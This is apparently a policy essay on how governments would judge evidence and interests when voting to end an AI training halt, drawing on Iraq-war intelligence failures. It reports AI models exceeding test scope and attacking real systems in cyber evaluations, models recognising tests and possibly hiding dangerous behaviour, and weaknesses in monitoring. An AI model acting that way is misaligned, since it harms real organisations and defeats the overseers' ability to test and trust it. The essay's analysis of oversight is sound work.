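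Better evidence explains only part of this resistance. The inspectors' reports gave every member a reason to wait that it had not had in November. But the German chancellor had ruled out taking part in a war during his summer 2002 election campaign, when his intelligence service still officially stood by Curveball. Decisions also followed evidence only loosely in Australia and Canada, neither of which was on the Council. The Arms Control Association reported that an official inquiry had found Australia's assessments more cautious than the American and British ones and closer to the facts, yet Australia joined the invasion. Canada stayed out, but its prime minister had reacted against the war early on and the intelligence only reinforced his view, according to *But he has nothing on at all!* (Sayle, 2010). Evidence did not drive the supporters either. The Butler Committee found that no new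 intelligence on Iraq lay behind Britain's move towards stronger action in spring 2002, and Heazle, a professor of international relations, argues that the invasion was a failure of policy, not intelligence.

There were interests on both sides. Iraq owed Russia billions of dollars, and French and Russian oil companies hoped to work in Iraq. Mexico and Chile depended heavily on trade with the United States but still withheld their support. If a vote against a country's own interest counts for more, their refusal should count for more than French or Russian opposition. But the war was very unpopular in Mexico and Chile, so their leaders also had an interest in refusing.

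The best-documented motive is a demand for stronger proof. In March 2002 British officials advised ministers that the permanent members and most of the Council would want incontrovertible proof of large-scale activity, and that the intelligence available then was not good enough. Yet President Chirac announced on 10 March 2003 that France would vote no whatever the circumstances, which suggests an objection to war itself, or at least to war that month. The two motives are hard to separate because a government that dislikes war will ask for more proof before starting one.

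The value of a high threshold depends on which explanation is right. If the holdouts had better evidence, the threshold is a safeguard, because when twelve of fifteen votes are needed, four well-informed states can stop eleven misinformed ones. If they were protecting contracts, the threshold produced the right result by luck, and it would have protected Iraq just as well if the weapons had existed.

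If the holdouts wanted more proof, a high voting threshold can protect against an error that all the voters share. Suppose the same misleading reports persuade all fifteen states that the odds favour action by 9 to 1. Ten of them would act on odds of 5 to 1, but the other five require 50 to 1. The mistaken action would then pass if ten votes were required, but not if eleven were. Even unanimity gave no protection in the earlier example, where misleading evidence convinced every state, because all the states had the same standard of proof. This is a reason for a vote on ending an AI halt to include some governments that are unusually hard to convince. But the five stricter states would also block a safe resumption whenever the evidence for it was no better than 9 to 1.

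The United States and Britain still went to war, arguing that earlier resolutions already gave them authority. A voting threshold for ending an AI halt would be equally weak if a state that lost the vote could resume training anyway.

### The opposite error

Iraq is only one case, and the inquiries examined it closely because the intelligence was wrong. Shared intelligence that proves correct rarely gets an inquiry, so the case cannot show how often allies mislead one another. Governments also believed in a danger that did not exist, which is the opposite of the error that would lead them to end an AI halt mistakenly, missing a real danger.

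Analysts had made that error about Iraq too, a decade earlier. After the Gulf War of 1991, American analysts learned that Iraq's nuclear programme had gone far beyond what any intelligence organisation had thought, and they also underestimated its biological programme until 1995. That year UN inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence that in 1988 it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian industry could use. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then admitted making about 30,000 litres of biological agents before the war and loading some into bombs and missile warheads. The import evidence and the defection were independent of each other, and Iraq's admission confirmed what they pointed to. The Butler Committee thought that the memory of such underestimates had a more lasting influence on later assessments than past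 overestimates did, so correcting one shared error probably contributed to the next.

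## Where states get their evidence about frontier AI

Before the Iraq war, about a hundred reports on mobile laboratories came from one informant. A government preparing for a resumption vote would also have a large file, mostly about the same few systems from the same few companies. The table lists what such a file might contain today. "Raw data" means the test results, logs and records themselves, rather than someone's account of them.

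| Item in the file | Who produces the raw data | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| A company's report on its own models | the company | governments, outside evaluators, the public |
| An outside evaluator's assessment | mostly the company, though the evaluator adds interviews and analysis | governments, the public |
| A state institute's test results | the institute, on a model the company supplies | its own government, allied institutes |
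| An index of AI capabilities | whoever ran the underlying tests, including companies | companies, evaluators, scientific panels |
| An international scientific report | others, whose work its writers review | mainly governments without testers of their own |
| Intelligence from an ally | the ally's agencies, perhaps partly through access to companies | the government that receives it |

### Companies and the evaluators they admit

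Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. In July 2026, a panel of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that confidence in a model's safety therefore depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

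For example, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* in August 2026. In it, the company argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that it had failed to notice. Misalignment here means goals or habits that its engineers did not intend. The argument draws on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained these ones, and its own tests. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

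Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, along with SecureBio and Accenture. The company says it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious users or competitors, so it shows the evaluators more than it makes public and lets them publish their conclusions.

Some evaluators see much more than others. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing. They could judge whether the report's argument was coherent, but they had no separate data to check its measurements against.

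METR's next assessment went much deeper. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A foreign ministry that reads it therefore has to trust both Anthropic's records and METR's judgment of them.

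### State institutes and their joint tests

A few governments test models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute tests leading systems before and after release and works with the country's cyber-security and defence science agencies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

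In the summer of 2026 the UK institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation at the institute. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

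No developer selected these data, so they are about as independent as evidence on a closed model can be. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and the company both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test. A state voting on resumption would very much want to know which explanation is right. If the institute and the company had published a joint account, the state might never have learned of the disagreement.

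The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to models before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the country's cyber-security agency lead that scheme, and it is unclear whether it will connect with the Center's tests or run separately. Even if it is separate, both would examine models that the same companies hand over.

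State institutes cooperate closely. Several formed an international network in November 2024 and began with a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. When several institutes run the same procedure on the same model, differing results can expose a mistake in running it, but the institutes learn much less about whether the procedure itself is good. The UN panel lists the network among forums that it calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

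The AI Security Institute has agreements to collaborate with the German government and the Australian institute, and it gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Inspect helps small countries start testing, but a bug or poor default setting in it could affect several countries' results at once. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* recommends the institute's data to decision makers "across the world". Governments that accept this offer do not increase the number of testers by using the data.

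The UN panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that most UN members depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

### Scientific reports and allied intelligence

In February 2026 more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, and its advisers include nominees from more than 30 countries, according to a summary of the same title by BISI, a British think tank. The experts reviewed existing research and ran no tests for the report. Some of them work for organisations that produce such research, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The UK institute houses the report's secretariat.

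The UN panel's report overlaps with the earlier report, so it is only partly a second opinion. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel cites the earlier report for the statement that safety depends on developers' goodwill, and for its central warning that governments may have to act before good evidence exists. Its charts of AI progress use figures from METR and from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities. Tanner and colleagues describe a meeting in July 2026 at which participants saw views on AI risk converging, partly because of these two reports. Some of that convergence comes from people relying on the same literature, some directly and others through a summary.

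The panel has done what its founders wanted. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and the United Nations (2026) presented their work as a shared foundation for policy ahead of a fuller report in 2027. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also describes the work as a common evidence base. Such a base helps governments negotiate because they can argue about the same facts. In a jury theorem, however, a fifteenth vote adds little to the first when both rest on the same evidence.

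Allied intelligence is harder to trace. An agency that watches foreign data centres or recruits somebody inside a foreign laboratory produces raw data that no company chose to release. Such intelligence may be the only source on military programmes, because the UN panel's mandate excludes them. But the National Security Agency helps lead the American scheme for access to models before release, so an American assessment shared as intelligence might rest on tests of a model that a company provided, and the ally receiving it may not be able to tell. Governments publish little about how much intelligence on frontier AI they exchange, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

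States' evidence about frontier AI ultimately comes from the internal records of a few companies, the tests that a few institutes and evaluators run on those companies' models, and whatever spies find out independently. The evidence about any one closed model probably has no more than three or four separate sources, however many documents cite them.

### Faults that would reach every reader

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes testing in which a pre-release Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. It is much less clear how much this changes a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate of the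 effect's size or even its direction.

If a model hides its dangerous behaviour during tests, extra testers help very little. Suppose three institutes test a dangerous model, and there is a 20% chance that it recognises every test and hides the danger. If it behaves normally, each institute independently has an 80% chance of noticing the danger. All three then clear the model 21% of the time, and a hundred institutes would still all clear it 20% of the time. If each institute missed the danger just as often but their errors were fully independent, three institutes would all clear it less than 5% of the time.

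If one of the three is replaced by a team that inspects the model's internal workings, the chance that all three clear the model falls to 12%. This team notices the danger only half the time, but that rate is the same whether or not the model hides the danger. Such inspection requires access to the model's weights, and the UN panel notes that outsiders can inspect closed models this way only if they get deeper access than usual.

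Other faults come from how the tests are set up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. The models had been told they were in a closed simulation, but a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It discovered the fourth only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, so anybody who relied on its July announcement, or on a summary of it, would have undercounted the incidents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. However, it used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The reviewer therefore came from the same family as the models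 under review, and the panels of AI judges showed that models tend to miss the same things.

The public version of a report can also sound more certain than the private one. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but thought that they might plausibly have crossed the company's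 early warning threshold already. A government with only the public text could not see how close the judgment was.

Errors about computation matter especially to a treaty that limits it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. A government that believed the higher estimates would think a cap gives more protection than it does. Suppose members think the best models took 10^27 operations and consider raising the cap to 10^25, which seems to leave a hundredfold margin. If one of those models actually took 5 × 10^25, the margin is only fivefold, and better algorithms would close it much sooner.

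In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers only most of the year's models, so the largest may have used more computation. Outsiders had to rely on estimates because the company was secretive, and they cannot settle the point because the correction comes from that same company.

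Sources sometimes appear to confirm one another when they do not. The UN panel's chart of progress comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which found that the best scores on its index of many tests grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. METR estimated that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. These findings compare different periods, and METR's baseline includes the faster pace of 2024, but an official reading quickly could take them as two reports of the same doubling.

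They also share a method, since METR's figure relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. According to an online note titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's software, took most of the roughly 300 models from Epoch's public data and added many private tests. The choice of data affects METR's estimate, which Bot Mutiny gives as 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 for all developers' models.

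Most of these faults would make resumption look safer than it is, but some would do the reverse. The UN panel warns that a model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, which would make it look more capable than it is. A government that fears capability would then keep the halt longer than necessary. Tests also become too easy over time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by showing an upper limit on the risk it poses, and a test that the model passes easily cannot show one. A cautious government might treat the missing limit as a sign of danger, while one eager to resume might overlook it.

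### Where separate evidence could come from

China is the most obvious second source of evidence. The UN panel counted 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. Chinese laboratories keep their own training records, and Chinese evaluators do not depend on Californian companies for access to models. If Chinese and American testers, working separately, both concluded that a safety method worked, their agreement would be stronger evidence than agreement from another allied institute. But the two governments would first have to believe each other's results, and each has reasons to doubt them.

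Cooperation may remove some of this independence. In July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capacity and benchmarks. Pooling would give more countries the means to test. But if everyone then used the pooled benchmarks, the problem that Inspect creates among allies would extend to China. Most of this problem would be avoided if the pool held several rival tests for each danger and members used different ones.

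Any state with enough computers can test open-weight models, retrain them and inspect their internal workings without anyone's permission. Several countries besides the United States and China develop such models, including France, the United Arab Emirates and Russia. Because open-weight models tend to lag behind the best closed ones, they are more useful for checking whether a test works than for learning what frontier models can do. For example, two institutes could try to detect deception in the same open model using different methods, and compare results only afterwards.

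At the UN in September 2026, President Macron said that countries must be able to "audit these models rather than depend on a handful of private actors", as the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. He also wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models. Auditors in each region would come closer to the independence that jury theorems require than a second or third committee reviewing the literature. They would still need access to closed models, because auditors who see only what the developer sends are reviewing the developer's evidence rather than gathering their own.

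### How a halt would change the supply

During a halt, nobody could lawfully train a new frontier model. In one way this would help evaluators greatly, because the UN panel's first complaint is that capabilities advance faster than anyone can measure them. With the models no longer changing, institutes could spend years on the same systems, repeat one another's experiments and retire bad tests.

The vote, however, concerns models that do not exist yet. Every state would have to extrapolate from the same models, those built before the halt, and if a dangerous trait appears only in larger ones, every state would miss it. One limitation Anthropic lists for its own risk assessment is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. More years of testing would make states surer about the old models, and they could easily mistake this for knowledge of the new ones.

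MIRI's draft would still allow monitored training runs of up to 10^24 operations, and many more countries could afford these than could afford a frontier run. Ten states might each train small models by a proposed safe method and see whether it fails. This could be the most independent evidence available during a halt, though a method that succeeded at 10^24 operations would still need to work at 100 times that scale to be safe for a run of 10^26.

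Meanwhile, several current sources would provide little or no new evidence. Without new releases, there would be no pre-release access, and companies would have less reason to write long safety cases. Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have each published their company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Without new frontier models, those records would gain no new data points. Pretraining loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. If the treaty let companies continue that stage, their models could become more capable while the published loss stayed the same.

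During a halt, the evidence would shift from what models can do to whether anyone is cheating. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) explain in detail how the last of these could work. Companies would log every use of their chips and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. Dean and Larsen think this basic scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Every member would rely on the companies' logs, so a flaw in the logging standard would mislead them all.

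According to participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe, the UN panel has a three-year mandate. A halt could easily last longer than that, so a treaty that relied on the panel's advice would need to give it a permanent successor.

### Measuring the overlap

No one appears to have published a measurement of how strongly the errors in national assessments of frontier AI are correlated. Counting the citations the assessments share would not measure this, since two ministries can read the same report and draw opposite conclusions.

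A treaty body could begin by recording states' assessments before they exchange them, because nobody can reconstruct the original assessments after a meeting. Each national team would write down a probability for each question on a common list, with the sources it used, and deposit a sealed copy. The teams would then share their reasoning and answer again. The first answers would show how similar the teams' views were before the exchange, and comparing them with the second would show how much discussion had brought their answers closer together.

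Measuring the teams' errors, and not only their agreement, requires some questions whose answers everybody later learns. A team could forecast whether an existing model will complete a given task once it has better tools, or identify which of several models contains a planted fault. The list of questions has to be long, because if the true correlation between two teams' errors is 0.5, fifty questions would typically narrow it only to between 0.26 and 0.68. For fifteen states, those correlations correspond to 3.2 and 1.4 effective votes. Two hundred questions would narrow the range to between 0.39 and 0.60.

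The body could also test where the correlation comes from by giving one raw dataset to one pair of teams and another, on the same model, to a second pair. If errors are as strongly correlated between the pairs as within them, the common cause lies in the model or in how the teams think, and separate data will not remove the correlation.

Until there are such records, the lists of sources allow a rough calculation. Suppose that each state's estimate gives weight w to one shared source and the rest to tests of its own, and that all these sources are equally accurate and err independently. The error correlation between any two states is then

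rho = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

| Weight on the shared source | Error correlation | Effective number of votes, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 8.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 1.1 |

The effective number of independent votes falls fastest when correlations are low, so if a state with good tests of its own gives even 40% of the weight to evidence that every other state has also read, the group loses much of the benefit of those tests. Real correlations could well be higher than the formula suggests, because it leaves out shared habits of thought and models that hide their behavior from every tester.

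More realistically, suppose that four of the fifteen states run their own tests and give the results the same weight as the shared source, while the other eleven rely on the shared source alone. The average of the four testers' estimates is as precise as the average of 3.2 separate sources, but the average of all fifteen states' estimates is only as precise as the average of 1.3.

The eleven will not give up their votes, so the better remedy is to have some of them test models themselves. The UN panel suggests national and regional safety institutes, and a treaty could fund three or four of these for members that cannot afford one alone. The treaty could assign each institute a different method. For example, one could run behavioural tests, another could inspect models' internal workings, and a third could collect reports of incidents from ordinary use. The treaty could also require developers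 to deposit copies of their existing models when the halt begins, so that an institute founded ten years later can examine the models instead of relying on written accounts of them.

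## What states stand to gain or lose from an AI halt

Governments with good tests and honest forecasts could still want different outcomes from a vote on resumption. No halt exists, and no government appears to have said how it would vote on ending one. The nearest evidence is a set of speeches, a joint appeal and a few recorded votes, most from 2026, which mainly concern who should control AI and who should have access to it. Predictions of a resumption vote have to rely on these and on each state's place in the industry.

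The table is inference throughout. It assumes a cap on the computation used in training, with people still free to use existing models.

| Position | Reason to end the halt early | Reason to prolong it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state | its lead may shrink while rivals improve their methods under the cap | nobody may lawfully overtake it with a larger training run |
| Close follower | the cap may fix it in second place | it gains time to catch up in methods and chips |
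| Seller of chips and equipment | large training runs are large orders | running existing models also takes chips, and inspectors may insist on new, monitored ones |
| State with few laboratories | it wants the benefits of better models | it gains time to build skills and computing power |
| State that fears dependence | it may not train a frontier model of its own | the foreign models it relies on stop pulling further ahead |
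| State that fears catastrophe most | a secret project may be more dangerous than open, monitored training | safety research needs time |

Every row has an entry in both columns, so a state's position does not settle its vote.

### The leader and the follower

The United States has stated its view most bluntly. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The Global Times reported that the government would encourage the technology instead of reining it in, but would also watch it closely. According to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), other leaders think Washington is reluctant to address the risks of a technology that drives American growth and share prices. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said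 he hears Trump saying that only beating China matters. This account of American motives comes from leaders on the other side of the dispute, but it is consistent with the speech.

Trump's speech is weak evidence that the United States would vote to end a halt early. He was refusing to enter a halt, whereas an American government that had signed one would already have changed many of its views, and the vote ten years later would fall to its successor.

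A halt could also suit the leader for a while. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months and points out that a cap on computation would not stop progress, because training data and algorithms would keep improving. If China closed one month of the gap every four months, the lead would disappear after 28 months, less than half of the five years Finke proposes for the first phase. On those assumptions, the leader has most reason to resume in the first two years, while it is still ahead. It has much less reason to resume early if it keeps the customers for its existing models and its rivals improve slowly.

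Finke argues that the size of the lead should also affect which exit conditions the parties choose. A party that is far ahead and mainly concerned about risk can accept a condition that tracks the danger accurately, even if it is hard to verify. As its lead shrinks, it should become less patient with such a condition and might try to replace it with one that is quicker to check.

China's preferences are less clear. It supported the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and had not signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models when it was published. None of this shows whether China would want a long or short halt. Because it is behind, it would gain from a period in which American companies could not use their larger supply of advanced chips for bigger training runs, and it might prefer to resume only once its own chips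 were as good. If it expected never to catch up under the cap, it would have reason to end the halt sooner. With only these two governments on MIRI's council, each could withhold its consent until the other made concessions.

### Control, access and dependence

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, is the clearest statement from governments worried about losing control of AI. The text is on the Finnish president's website. At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to the Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), though news reports often gave the number of countries as 22. Two of the leaders were Finnish, and one was the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea were among the countries that had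 not signed.

The call asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability. It does not ask for a halt. It says that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which may have made it easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign.

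Norway and Finland would probably demand more proof of safety than the United States before agreeing to end the halt. This is less certain for signatories such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which want to be centres of the AI industry and gave up nothing by signing.

Many other governments worry more about exclusion than about loss of control. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements from the same week. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country takes seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", by which he meant that a few countries or companies could use a slowdown to control access.

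MIRI's draft treaty would limit training runs to 10^24 operations, so a Pakistani company could not lawfully repeat a larger run that an American company had completed before the treaty. It would have to buy access to the American model or wait for algorithms that achieve the same result with less computation. Pakistan would also have no vote on lifting the cap. A government with Dar's view might accept the halt if it came with access and a say, and press to end it if it came with neither, so it could well change sides without learning anything new about safety.

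Nigeria's vice president, reading out President Tinubu's statement that same week, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." This suggests that Nigeria would vote early to resume. Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules, and Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo warned that the digital divide could become a divide in AI. These three countries' positions are compatible with a long halt, provided that poorer countries use it to catch up.

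Countries that want their own AI industries face a sharper conflict. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models, which a cap on training would restrict. President Macron wanted each region to be able to audit models, and said that France intends to take part in the frontier race. President Lula of Brazil criticised that race and accused technology companies of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. India and France might therefore want a halt to end early, and Brazil might want it to end later. But a halt would also stop American and Chinese companies from moving further ahead, and a country that cares mostly about avoiding dependence on them might value that more than the right to develop models it cannot yet afford.

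Countries that sell to the industry have said less about control, so their interests mostly have to be inferred. The Netherlands signed the call although a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A halt might threaten ASML's sales in a way that a call for testing does not. South Korea, which makes memory chips, spoke at the UN about sharing the benefits of AI and offered to host a global AI hub. The Congolese prime minister linked AI infrastructure to her country's cobalt, and South Africa drew a similar link to its own minerals. If a halt led companies to build fewer data centres, both countries would sell less to them. If companies instead spent the money on serving more users with existing models, the two countries' sales might change little.

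A country could also stay outside the halt. President Milei promised that Argentina would not regulate AI pre-emptively and would offer limited liability and tax incentives to companies whose AI agents do business there. A halt would make such an offer more attractive to a company that wanted to keep training, if it could get the chips. Because of this danger, Finke recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. If an outsider began to build, members would have a reason to resume training that was unrelated to whether training was safe.

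### Whether extinction gives every state the same interest

Many supporters of a halt would object that national interests, though relevant to trade in AI services, should not matter in a vote on human survival. They would argue that if superintelligence could kill everyone, no government gains by building it first, and an American has as much to lose as a Pakistani.

The objection is right when the risk is high enough and the halt holds. Let q be the probability that resumed training destroys everyone, G a state's gain if training goes well, and L its loss if it does not. A state that cares only about its own outcome should vote to resume when (1 − q) · G exceeds q · L, so the highest risk it will accept is G / (G + L). If it also thinks there is a probability c that somebody else will build an equally dangerous system in secret during the halt, prolonging the halt removes only part of the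 danger, and the highest acceptable risk becomes

G / (G + (1 − c) · L)

The table sets L at 100 for everyone, because extinction costs each state everything. The gains are illustrative.

| State | Gain if training goes well | Highest acceptable risk, if the halt holds | Highest acceptable risk, if secret training has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Follower | 4 | 3.8% | 7.4% |
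| State with few laboratories | 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| State that fears dependence | −1 | none | none |

If all four agree that the risk is 20%, they all vote to prolong, whatever each stands to gain. At 5%, only the leader votes to resume, unless they expect secret training, in which case the follower does too. At 0.5%, the first three vote to resume, but the last still votes to prolong because even safe training would leave it worse off. The shared fear of extinction therefore unites states only above a certain level of risk. A resumption vote is most likely after safety research has lowered the risk, but lowering the risk would also bring back the states' conflicts of interest.

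States do not agree on the risk either. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel warned on the Monday of the September meetings that current safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked the company Hugging Face. The next day, the Secretary-General called for "responsible pacing". Trump, Tinubu and Støre all had access to the same news but took very different positions.

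Two states with the follower's stakes will vote differently if one puts the risk at 2% and the other at 10%. A jury theorem might still help if the difference comes from honest error, but it will help much less if states' interests shape their beliefs. A government whose budget depends on AI companies may find reassuring studies more convincing, much as judges of the International Court of Justice tend, perhaps sincerely, to vote in favor of their own states. All the governments with large AI industries could then err in the same direction.

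Governments that agree on every figure can still vote differently because they have different time horizons. Suppose that ten more years of the halt would cut the risk of extinction from 4% to 2%. About 60 million people die each year, so about 7% of those now alive would die in that time. Suppose also that advanced AI would have saved a third of them. A government that counts only the living would then expect waiting to lose about 2.4% of them and save 2%, so it votes to resume. A government that also counts future generations votes to wait, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing. A third government, with an election in two years, may ignore both effects and consider only how resumption would affect the economy by then.

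Finke assumes that signatories would treat AI as seriously as governments treated nuclear war in the 1960s and hold similar beliefs about its economic benefits. He argues that states willing to negotiate a halt would probably share such a conviction. This is a good reason to expect treaty members to differ less than the speakers at the UN did. But Finke also expects members to press other states to join, and a government that joined under pressure would still have its doubts about the danger. The original signatories would also change governments over a long halt.

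### Recorded votes on AI

A government risks little by making a speech, but a recorded vote at least puts it on one side. The General Assembly voted on AI institutions twice in 2026.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstentions | Share in favour, ignoring abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing the scientific panel (February) | 117 | 2 | 2 | 98% |
| Russian draft on AI governance, in the Second Committee (November) | 79 | 57 | 47 | 58% |

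The first vote appointed the 40 members of the scientific panel. The United States demanded a recorded vote and voted no, as did Paraguay. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and objected to attempts to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large group of developing countries, regretted the vote and wanted developing countries to share in governing AI. American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did Russia and China, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*.

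The vote was 117 to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, because of his reported links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

The November vote took place in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. Russia's draft would confirm the UN as a place where governments discuss how non-military AI can serve development. It also covers support for the scientific panel and for a global dialogue on governing AI. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), listed Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The UN counted 47 abstentions. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), reported 42 abstentions but the same numbers for and against as the UN, and said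 that the full Assembly would consider the draft in December.

Countries that voted against the draft gave different reasons. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Britain objected that it lacked consensus. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before that process had properly begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Norway, Switzerland, Japan and Paraguay also voted no.

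On the other side, Russia denied that the draft would duplicate existing work. Its delegate told Sputnik that the draft's supporters did not want a handful of states and corporations to dictate their digital future. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real part in making AI and its rules. Mexico voted yes but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next dialogue.

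Both votes concerned institutions, not the safety of any AI system, so the results don't show how states would judge evidence for resumption, only how they align. Norway, for example, voted with the United States against a text on AI governance two months after helping to launch the call for control of frontier models. An observer with only the vote count might have thought the two governments agreed on AI risk, though their leaders had said nearly opposite things in September.

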